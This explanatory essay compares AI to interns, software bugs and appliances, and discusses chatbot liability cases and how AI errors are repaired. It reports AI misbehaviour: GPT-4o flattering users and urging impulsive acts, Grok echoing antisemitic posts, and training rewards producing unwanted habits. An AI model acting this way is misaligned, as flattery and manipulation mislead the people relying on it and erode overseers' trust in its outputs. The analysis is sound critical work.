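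A model's errors can also spread further than an intern's. An intern's misunderstanding of a filing deadline causes a problem for one office, while a widely used model that has learned the wrong deadline may give the same wrong answer to every firm that asks. But when the developer corrects the model, the correction also reaches every firm that uses it.

An intern who finds no case in the client's favour has a strong motive to admit it, because inventing one would be ruinous. A chatbot has no licence that a court could suspend and no career that a bad memo could damage. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text drafted by AI. One reason he gave was that lawyers swear an oath, whereas AI systems "hold no allegiance to any client". In a chatbot, any restraint against inventing cases has to come from training, and training that rewards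 answers people like can work against it. A speaker at a 2026 ABA technology conference, quoted by the ABA Journal (2026), called this "the sycophant problem" and advised lawyers to use tools that draw on a limited set of documents.

The last difference is what happens after a correction. An intern who is told on Monday that a case has been overruled will probably remember on Tuesday. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction stays in the text of that conversation, but the model's weights do not change. Some products save notes for later conversations, and developers may use the exchange to train a future model, but the user usually can't tell whether either has happened. A firm will therefore have to repeat many of the corrections it makes to a chatbot. The D.C. Bar worried instead that ChatGPT might retain the cases it had invented for Schwartz and offer them to other lawyers, but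 it gave no evidence that this had happened.

### How many errors get past the reviewer

The intern comparison suggests that review will solve the problem, and simple arithmetic shows how far it can. Suppose a large firm has a chatbot draft N memos, a share e of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch a share d of those errors. The number of wrong memos that leave the office is

N × e × (1 − d)

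If 5% of 10,000 memos are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 100 wrong memos remain (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 100). Review has cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, a large improvement that still leaves 100 clients with bad advice. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would also leave some errors.

Suppose also that a review takes half an hour, so that checking every memo takes 5,000 hours. A better model reduces the number of errors but makes each remaining one more expensive to find:

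| Memos wrong before review | Reviewers catch | Wrong memos sent out | Review hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 80% | 100 | 12.5 |
| 100 (1%) | 80% | 20 | 62.5 |
| 100 (1%) | none, because the firm has stopped reviewing | 100 | – |

A firm whose reviewers go 60 hours without finding an error will be tempted to give them other work. If it does, clients will receive exactly as many wrong memos as they did with the worse model. The D.C. Bar anticipated this pressure, noting that the time and cost of verification may at some point outweigh the benefit of using the tool.

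The figure of 100 is also only an average. If the 500 errors are unrelated, usually between about 80 and 120 will get through. Now suppose that all 500 come from one misreading of a statute, and that there is an 80% chance that the reviewers know the statute well enough to spot it. They will then catch either every error or none. The average is still 100, but the firm has a one-in-five chance of sending out 500 wrong memos. Interns rarely present that risk, because 50 interns would not all misread the statute in the same way.

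### From intern to expert and colleague

As models improved, the companies that sell them began comparing them to more qualified people. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The comparison recognizes the models' ability, and "intern" poorly describes a system that can settle famous open questions in mathematics. But ranking models by level of schooling implies that all their skills improve together. Calling a model an expert, unlike calling it an intern, also implies that users needn't check its work, since people consult experts on matters they can't judge themselves.

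A model's ability is weak grounds for treating it as an authority. Even the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis's ranking got about 22% of the questions wrong. A human expert would more often have recognised the limits of her knowledge, and a client could have asked her to explain the basis for her opinion. In February 2024, a federal court in New York expected the same explanation for an answer from ChatGPT. A law firm had asked the court to approve its fees and offered ChatGPT's answer about reasonable hourly rates as a "cross-check". The D.C. Bar quotes the court as calling this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive". The firm had not identified what information ChatGPT relied on or shown that any of it was real.

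"Colleague" became common as companies began to sell agents that carry out whole tasks. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, predicted that companies' IT departments would become the human resources departments of AI agents. "Colleague" suits a system that works for hours without instructions, but people check colleagues even less than they check interns. LoDuca trusted a human colleague in this way. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, so he read the brief for "flow" and grammar and did not look at any of the cases. Castel records his testimony that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

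Calling AI a colleague also leaves unclear who should supervise it. FRB Law asks whether a firm's managing partner, IT director or ethics partner is supposed to oversee AI, and warns that everyone may assume somebody else is doing it. Mollick has also moved on from the intern analogy. In a September 2025 essay, he compared working with the newest systems to working with wizards, who produce impressive results through steps that the user can't see or easily check. This analogy describes the difficulty better than "colleague" does, but it doesn't suggest a solution.

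### Who answers for an intern?

If an intern gives a customer bad advice, the customer can usually recover damages from the employer under vicarious liability. The intern analogy makes a company that uses a chatbot look like the employer, and the chatbot's maker look like the university where the intern studied. However, an injured person may also be able to sue the maker under product liability.

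The firm's liability for the memos depends on which of two rules applies. Under negligence, the firm is liable for its own failure to supervise, so if it reviewed all 10,000 memos with proper care, it might owe nothing for the 100 errors that got through. Under vicarious liability, careful supervision would be no defence, and the firm would have to pay wherever the memo's author had been at fault. The second rule is better for the client, but it doesn't fit software well because it makes a business liable for a wrong that a person committed, and in law a chatbot is not a person and cannot be careless. Courts that want to hold a business responsible for its software therefore need either another legal basis or a person who was at fault. In *Mata*, two lawyers were at fault, and Castel made their firm share the penalty under a federal rule that normally holds law firms jointly responsible for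 their lawyers' violations.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company's chatbot, the tribunal used one of those other routes to reach the result that vicarious liability would have given. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could book at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

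Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, because an airline is normally liable for what its employees tell customers. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found the airline itself negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the information there was accurate. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. By that reasoning, the pharmacy in the earlier example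 could not escape liability by pointing out that the correct dose of fever syrup was on a different page.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts. It also isn't really about language models, because Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a chatbot that runs on a language model.

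*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, compares software to a person who acts for an employer, a comparison that is unfavorable to the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

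American employment discrimination law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff traditionally did. She contrasted this with ordinary office software such as a spreadsheet, which does not take part in the decision. She wrote that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her ruling treats Workday, a company that can pay damages, as the agent, rather than its software. The employer can still be liable too, so the ruling adds a defendant, whereas comparing the software to an intern would leave only the employer to sue.

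In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to people aged 40 and over whom employers had rejected through Workday's platform since September 2020. The ruling is preliminary, and Workday can ask the court to reverse it after both sides have gathered evidence. Lin did not decide whether the software had discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did.

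## AI errors as software bugs

When a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug, someone who calls the error a bug expects an engineer to find and fix it. They will also infer that the error is an exception and won't return once fixed.

In his October 2025 essay "Why your boss isn't worried about AI", Boyd Kane argues that these inferences are wrong. He writes that, over 40 years, the software industry has convinced the public that bugs can do serious damage, but also that engineers can fix them, even if the repair is slow and expensive. A boss who asks why an expert can't find the missing semicolon in ChatGPT is reasoning sensibly, but from experience with a different kind of system.

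Kane gives no evidence of what the public believes, but a survey partly supports him. According to AIGazine, the Searchlight Institute surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025. Mishra (2026) reports in *How do people think AI works?* that 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% knew that it predicts words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better. If either of the first two beliefs were true, someone could correct a wrong dose by editing one entry or one line. But the survey didn't ask how errors could be fixed, so the people who held these beliefs may not have drawn that conclusion.

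### Five beliefs about software

Kane lists five beliefs he considers true of ordinary software but false of AI. He also posted the essay to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI*. In the comments reproduced by frontpage, many programmers thought he had made ordinary software sound too orderly.

- Flaws come from mistakes in the code. Kane says that an AI system's flaws usually come from its training data, which nobody can read in full. One popular dataset, FineWeb, has about 11 trillion words and would take a reader more than 85,000 years. A programmer objected that ordinary software can also be vulnerable because of the platform it runs on or the way someone installed it.
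- Careful reading will find the mistake. With a model, Kane argues, developers can only guess which data caused a behaviour. But reading often fails with ordinary programs too, especially when they do several things at once and a fault depends on the timing.
- A fixed bug stays fixed. After retraining, developers know only that the behaviour has gone for the prompts they tested. Programmers replied that old bugs return so often that there is a name for it, "regression", and a special kind of test to catch it.
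- The same input gives the same output. Kane concedes that this can hold for a model given exactly the same prompt, but adding a question mark may change the answer, and most companies deliberately add some variation.
- Software can meet a specification written in advance. Developers can train a model to write English or code, but they can't guarantee that it will never tell a user to commit a crime. His critics answered that specifications for ordinary software are often incomplete, and that customers change their minds halfway through.

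Kane also rejects the hope that AI will mature as old software does. Several programmers doubted that old software is any better than new software, since the worst of it has disappeared. Another explained that years of use make a program dependable even when its faults remain. He imagined a program that crashes whenever a name contains an apostrophe, and a receptionist who keeps a sticky note on her monitor as a reminder. Because the crashes are predictable, she can work around them.

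Kane had admitted in a footnote that his generalisations break down for some complex systems, and a critic replied that this exception covers most software. Kane then argued that it makes sense to speak of "all the bugs" in a program because it has a countable number of lines, whereas a neural network is continuous. This isn't convincing, because a network stored on a computer is finite too, and a single bad line can fail on an endless variety of inputs. His case is stronger if it rests on what engineers can read. A programmer can understand what a line of code is for and often work out what it will do with untried inputs, but nobody can do that with a weight in a neural network.

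One critic worried that Kane was giving AI companies an excuse. If the public accepts that nobody can fix a model the way they would fix a program, it may stop asking for things that companies can provide, such as better tests and clear rules about who pays when a model fails. Kane replied that he regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous and wanted people to be more careful.

### How programmers repair a bug

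Suppose a conventional dosing program contains the line

dose = 15 × weight

which gives the right number of milligrams if the weight is in kilograms. A parent enters 22 pounds, which is about 10 kilograms, and the program recommends 330 milligrams instead of 150. The programmer first reproduces the fault by entering 22 pounds herself. She follows the calculation until she locates the line, and changes it so that it converts pounds to kilograms. Then she runs the program again and adds this case to its automatic tests. Under the standard described in *AI Is Not Software*, a program that fails even one such test is incorrect and needs fixing.

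She can see from the new line that it converts every weight in pounds correctly, including those she never tested. But her fix can still cause an error elsewhere. If a hospital's version of the program already converts weights before they reach this line, it will now convert them twice and recommend less than half the right dose.

Software bugs can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026 in its programming assistant. Engineers wanted the software to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and the engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, found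 the bug when they later gave it the relevant code.

Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive to users because of faulty code. The model's weights had not changed, and correcting the code solved the problem, but users could easily have blamed the model. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic also blamed "infrastructure bugs alone" for a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

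### What developers do to a model instead

If a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose because of what its model has learned, developers can change the model, its instructions or the software around it.

| Repair | What it can guarantee | Where the failure can go |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on different data | Nothing about any particular answer, though tests can estimate the new error rate | The new model may fail on questions that the old one answered correctly |
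| Fine-tune it, by training it further on chosen examples | Again nothing certain, though it often works well on questions like the examples | A lesson about one medicine can spread, so that the model also refuses harmless questions about vitamins |
| Change its instructions | That the model receives the new text, but not that it will follow it | A sentence written for one situation can alter answers in others |
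| Filter its answers | That nothing matching an exact rule gets through, if the filter is ordinary code that works | The filter blocks some correct answers, and a wrong one in different words gets past |
| Check each dose against a table | That the dose shown matches the table | The model may look up the wrong medicine, or the table may be wrong |

Nobody can read the weights to confirm that retraining or fine-tuning has worked, so developers depend on tests. If a retrained model's true error rate is e, the chance that it answers n test questions without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 5% when e is 3/n. Answering 1,000 questions without an error is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. If parents ask a million questions a week, an error rate of 0.3% still means 3,000 wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what parents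 will ask, which is rarely true.

Instructions are quick to change, but their effects are hard to predict. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers in programming sessions under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks beforehand and found no harm. It withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it, when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance on one test.

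### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

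The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's short first statement as thin but was delighted with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Nobody had written an instruction to flatter people, but users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

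The model had also scored well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Very little in this account is an ordinary software bug. The flattery arose in training, and people who had been warned decided to release the model. Only the remedy came from standard software practice. A company that keeps a model's old weights can restore them exactly, as it can restore an old version of a program.

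A rollback is dependable because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, but for the same reason it doesn't repair anything. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it restored an earlier model with whatever weaknesses that model had, and it still had to work out how to train a better one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company announced the rollback and said it was still testing fixes.

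### Grok's offensive posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally restored abandoned instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed them, reorganised the system and published its new instructions.

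Accidentally restoring old instructions is an ordinary software bug, and the usual fix is to delete them. xAI had given a similar explanation in May, when it blamed Grok's false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans on an employee who had bypassed its code review.

But the July instructions were English sentences, and they look too mild to explain why Grok praised Hitler. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. No engineer could have deduced the result from these lines. To find out which ones mattered, xAI's staff had to remove parts of the instructions and see how Grok's replies changed.

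xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. Its explanation stops there. The values that gave way so easily came from training, and deleting three sentences did not strengthen them. Grok's account nevertheless told users that the company had "fixed a bug".

Another failure followed within days. xAI's new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The first failure had helped to cause this one, and removing the old instructions could not have prevented it. xAI's response, quoted in Willison (2025), was to adjust the instructions again, monitor the results and make further adjustments as needed.

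### Tracing a habit to its source

Kane considered it basically impossible to trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that came close to doing so. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The problem grew worse with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all answers but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

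OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the outputs with creatures in 76% of the datasets it examined. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples probably reinforced it.

OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words from its training data and retired Nerdy. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same problem. OpenAI resorted to an instruction that suppressed mentions of goblins in its programming tool.

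Kane was therefore too pessimistic about finding causes, but largely right about repairs. OpenAI needed months to identify a reward that encouraged mentions of goblins, and removing that reward did not fix a model that had already learned the habit. These mentions are also unusually easy to investigate because a computer can count them, while no single word identifies a wrong dose or a flattering answer.

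### "Grown, not built"

People who reject the bug comparison often say that AI is grown, not built, a phrase that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei explained that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, while nobody specified how a language model should summarise a document. Developers choose the design, data and training method, much as a gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but they don't determine the exact shape of what grows.

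The analogy of growing AI rather than building it describes well how a model gets its weights. It implies that some errors will surprise the people who made the system, and that they can guide its development more easily than they can edit the result. But it can also make a model sound more mysterious than it is. In *AI Is Grown, Not Built*, Twyman likens AI to the crops in his uncle's garden and writes that no one understands how it works. However, the goblin investigation revealed a good deal about how a model works.

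The slogan that AI is "grown, not made" overstates the contrast with ordinary software. In "No Silver Bullet", an essay from the 1980s, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that programmers should grow software too, because it had become too complex to specify accurately in advance. Chatbots also include much that people built. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott accepts that language models are hard to understand but points out that they are products of human research, engineering and design.

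Developers can also learn more about how their models work. Amodei hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal a model's faults, and Anthropic aimed to detect most of them reliably by 2027. In one experiment, a team planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of tools for examining the network. Anthropic can also strengthen a single concept inside a model. When it did this with the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Developers can therefore edit a model from the inside, but these edits, like other repairs, can have side effects.

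Critics worry most about what "grown" implies for responsibility. IT Brief Australia, in an article on the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, warns that responsibility becomes "diffuse" when a system's goals emerge from training. Brookings similarly objects to language that treats AI as a person, because saying that a system "decided" something draws attention away from the company that configured and tested it. "Grown" could have the same effect without giving the system any human traits, since plants grow by themselves.

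Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes modern AI as cultivated more than constructed. The newsletter *When the Vatican reads the source code* took this to mean that "the rhetoric of human control has to be rewritten". But in a passage reproduced in Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV's Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope tells developers that they bear a particular responsibility for their design choices and must ensure that what they cultivate is "a genuine good". The pope's reading is better, because developers who can't predict exactly how an AI system will turn out have more reason to test it before they sell it.

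### Releasing first and correcting later

If companies could patch AI as they patch other software, an early release would carry little risk, because any failure would last only until the next update. Company documents contain some of this reasoning. In its report on GPT-4o, OpenAI says that its tests won't catch everything, that real use helps it spot problems, and that it will "keep moving quickly to fix issues". xAI takes the same approach, promising further adjustments as needed.

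OpenAI also decided that it had relied too much on correcting problems after release. Before the incident, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not normally stop a release. It promised to hold back models that showed these problems, even when trial users liked them, and to let volunteers try some models before release. Anthropic, after its troubles in 2026, promised broader tests, longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable.

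Releasing software early reveals failures that no laboratory test would find. Anthropic found all three of its mistakes with Claude Code because users reported problems. Those users were programmers, who could see that the tool was forgetting things and could usually undo its work. People who enjoy flattery seldom report it, however, and users' approval had helped get the flattering version of GPT-4o released. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and although OpenAI could restore the old model within a day, it could not reverse any impulsive decisions users had made over the weekend.

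Sometimes the only quick way to correct an AI error is to switch the feature off. One commenter on Kane's essay recalled that Apple had done this for a while with its AI notification summaries, which had been wildly inaccurate.

None of these documents shows that a company released a model because the public expects patches. Companies also release early to keep up with competitors, and they would have that motive whatever people called the errors. The word "bug" may still make a promised fix sound like a sufficient remedy. An update helps the father with the fever syrup only if it arrives before he asks his question, and he is unlikely to report an error he can't recognise.

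## AI compared with heaters, boilers, motors and food

Comparing AI with a hazardous but ordinary product, such as an electric heater, implies that standards, inspection and liability would make AI safe too. A heater can burn down a house, but many people trust one enough to leave it running in a child's bedroom. They do so because engineers know how heaters start fires, safety standards call for a switch that cuts the power if the heater tips over, and a family can sue the manufacturer if the switch fails. The comparison treats AI failures as defects that known engineering can prevent, and for which the manufacturer should pay if they occur. Unlike the word "bug", it also suggests that the product should be made safe before it is sold.

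The best-documented comparisons are with other products, including toasters, cars, boilers and sandwiches. AI is also compared with electric motors, but the best-known motor comparison is an argument against regulating the makers of AI models.

### A toaster or an automobile

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots had helped cause a child's death or breakdown. In the hearing transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), Senator Richard Blumenthal calls AI a product, "like a toaster or an automobile except it's intangible". He was responding to AI companies' argument that a chatbot is a service, which matters because product liability law generally covers only products. He also objected to companies blaming parents for not supervising their children, saying that a driver whose car has defective brakes is not at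 fault for hitting a tree.

The brake comparison is about whether the problem can be fixed as well as who is to blame. Blumenthal said that technology companies had been telling him for 20 years that the safeguards he wanted were impossible, and that events had repeatedly proved them wrong. Matthew Raine, one of the parents, whose son Adam died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT shuts down conversations on some political topics, so OpenAI could have made it do the same for suicide.

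Adam's case also shows how a chatbot's safeguards differ from brakes. Senator Amy Klobuchar, citing Raine's written testimony, noted that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times and then continued the conversation. The safeguard worked only some of the time. An engineer can test a brake by pressing the pedal at a known speed and measuring the stopping distance, but a chatbot's safeguard has to detect danger in whatever words a teenager uses, after months of conversation as well as in the first minute.

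Some other safeguards really are like brakes. Ordinary software can end a conversation or keep children out of an app, though checking ages accurately is harder. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that tests technology for families, asked the senators for reliable age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors, neither of which depends on teaching a model to behave well.

### What made steamboats safer

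A toaster is a mature product, and few people remember how its makers learned to prevent fires. The history of steamboat boilers is better documented. By one estimate, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed the country's first federal safety regulation in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

The 1838 act required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. The inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also made an explosion sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This rule had little effect, because people at the time seldom sued and many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

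Congress tried again in 1852 with an act that required government inspectors to test each boiler on passenger boats every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. It also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and licences for engineers and pilots. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

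Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared accidents on the western rivers with the amount of travel. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before any federal law | 3.5 | 27 |
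| 1839–1851, under the first act | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the second act | 0.2 | 3 |

The table seems to show that both laws worked, since the explosion rate fell by about three quarters each time. But it had been falling before Congress did anything, from an average of 4.4 in 1825–1829 to 2.3 in 1833–1837. To separate the laws from this trend, Langlois and his co-authors fitted an equation to the 36 years of data:

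ln(explosion rate) = a − 0.176T + 1.747A + 4.129C − 1.049L

T counts the years, A and C are the logarithms of the boats' average age and of how crowded they were, and L is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. Since e^(−1.049) is about 0.35, the explosion rate after the 1852 act was about 65% lower than the trend alone would predict. Adding a similar term for the 1838 act never made a statistically significant difference.

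They also extended the earlier pattern into the 1850s to estimate what would have happened without the second law. The estimate for 1853 is 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles, compared with an actual rate of 0.22. The estimate for 1860 is 0.37, and the actual rate was still 0.22. The law's estimated benefit therefore shrank over the decade, because boilers would have become safer even without it.

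The study can't prove that the 1852 act caused the improvement, because other changes came at about the same time. One was the independent water pump, which crews called a "doctor" and which became widespread just before 1852. Earlier, most boats' pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. The fire kept burning at the dock while the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks. Independent pumps solved this problem. However, Langlois and colleagues found no significant drop when they set the law's start date to 1848 or 1850 in their analysis, which is some evidence that the act itself mattered.

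The history of steamboats supports part of the appliance comparison. A strict inspection law probably saved many lives, but a vague law and the threat of lawsuits had no measurable effect. Lawsuits may work better for AI, because the largest AI companies, unlike many steamboat owners, can afford to pay damages, and American families have shown that they will sue.

### Steam engines and software

In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, compared software to early steam engines in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software". Engineers had built ever more powerful engines before anyone understood why boilers burst. Early safety devices worked less well than expected because their designers had misunderstood what caused accidents, and operators got most of the blame. Leveson warned that software engineers were also putting their products in charge of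 dangerous equipment without a sound scientific basis.

Leveson was writing about conventional software, but her argument also applies to what the toaster analogy leaves out. Toaster manufacturers know how toasters cause fires, whereas the developers of a language model often can't say why it gave a particular answer. The boiler of 1830 is a closer match. Many people then believed that water inside a boiler could break down into hydrogen and oxygen and explode. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this between 1831 and 1836, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. Their funding is considered the first federal grant for scientific research. Only 500 separate copies of their report were printed, and confusion about what caused explosions continued for another decade. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have improved safety more than the regulations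 did.

Even so, inspectors in 1852 could identify weak boilers with a pressure test, without a complete theory of steam. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure has a margin of safety at normal pressure, at least until it corrodes or someone damages it.

A chatbot can't be tested the way a boiler can, because it has no single quantity, like pressure, that an inspector could raise by half. Passing a thousand test questions is some evidence of how it will handle similar questions, but little evidence of how it will handle a frightened teenager's hundredth message. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) criticise American and European regulators for presuming that benchmarks can validate AI the way crash tests validate cars. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed rules are poorly suited to such a varied and fast-changing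 technology. They prefer "leashes", flexible rules that make each company manage the risks of its own system under supervision.

These objections apply to certifying an AI system as safe overall, but not to testing it for particular dangers. An inspector could check whether a pharmacy's chatbot sends every question about children's doses to a pharmacist, even if nobody can certify everything else it might say.

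### Less regulated than a sandwich shop

Max Tegmark compares AI with food in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a 2026 interview with Democracy Now! Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. He imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York, where a health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. Tegmark replies that he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists and some superintelligent robots he can't control. The inspector has to answer, "OK, Max, that's all legal."

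Tegmark is right that no general American law gives an official the routine power to inspect a chatbot and stop its sale, as a health inspector can inspect a restaurant and close it. But companies that don't need permission to sell a chatbot can still face legal consequences. A company whose AI girlfriend harmed a child could expect a lawsuit, and knowingly helping terrorists to make weapons is a crime whatever tool the helper uses. Some laws also cover AI directly. In 2025 California passed one on companion chatbots and another that makes the largest developers publish safety plans, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain practices.

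Tegmark also says that society has safety standards for "sandwiches, for cars, for medicines", and that companies can't release such products until they meet them. These standards are enforced in very different ways. A restaurant needs a permit and gets occasional inspections, but nobody approves each recipe. In the United States, car manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards, and the government can order a recall later. Of the three, only a new medicine needs a regulator's approval before sale, based on trial evidence that it is safe and effective. Tegmark's proposal is closest to the rules for medicines because he wants AI companies to demonstrate safety before release, so comparing AI with a sandwich makes the proposal sound more modest than it is.

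The comparison also depends on inspectors knowing what to look for. Rats are easy to recognise, and everyone agrees that they don't belong in a kitchen, but there is much less agreement about what would count as a comparable hazard in a language model. In the same interview, Tegmark describes the newest systems as an "alien type of being" that can pursue its own goals. If he is right, food safety is too weak a model for AI regulation, because an AI system, unlike food, might try to get past an inspector.

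### Motors, blenders and SB 1047

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, uses a household appliance to argue for the opposite conclusion in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He accepts that some products need regulation but distinguishes a technology from its applications. He calls the electric motor a technology, and the blender or electric car that contains it an application. Regulators can list the risks of a blender, but a motor has so many uses that its risks are hard to assess in general. He compares an AI model to the motor and a program for medical diagnosis to the blender.

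Ng objected to rules that single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but argued that either could power a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. He would regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by Willison (2023), similarly compared limits on the size of models to limits on the size of databases.

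In 2024 Ng used the comparison in the debate over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to assess the risk of catastrophic harm, take precautions and be able to shut a model down. Ng wrote that the same motor could go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held manufacturers liable whenever someone used a motor harmfully, they would stop making motors or make only tiny ones.

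Supporters of the bill answered that it did not create liability for every misuse. Senator Scott Wiener, its author, pointed out that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, while his bill concerned only catastrophic harm and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. In an open letter in August 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill light-touch and wrote that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

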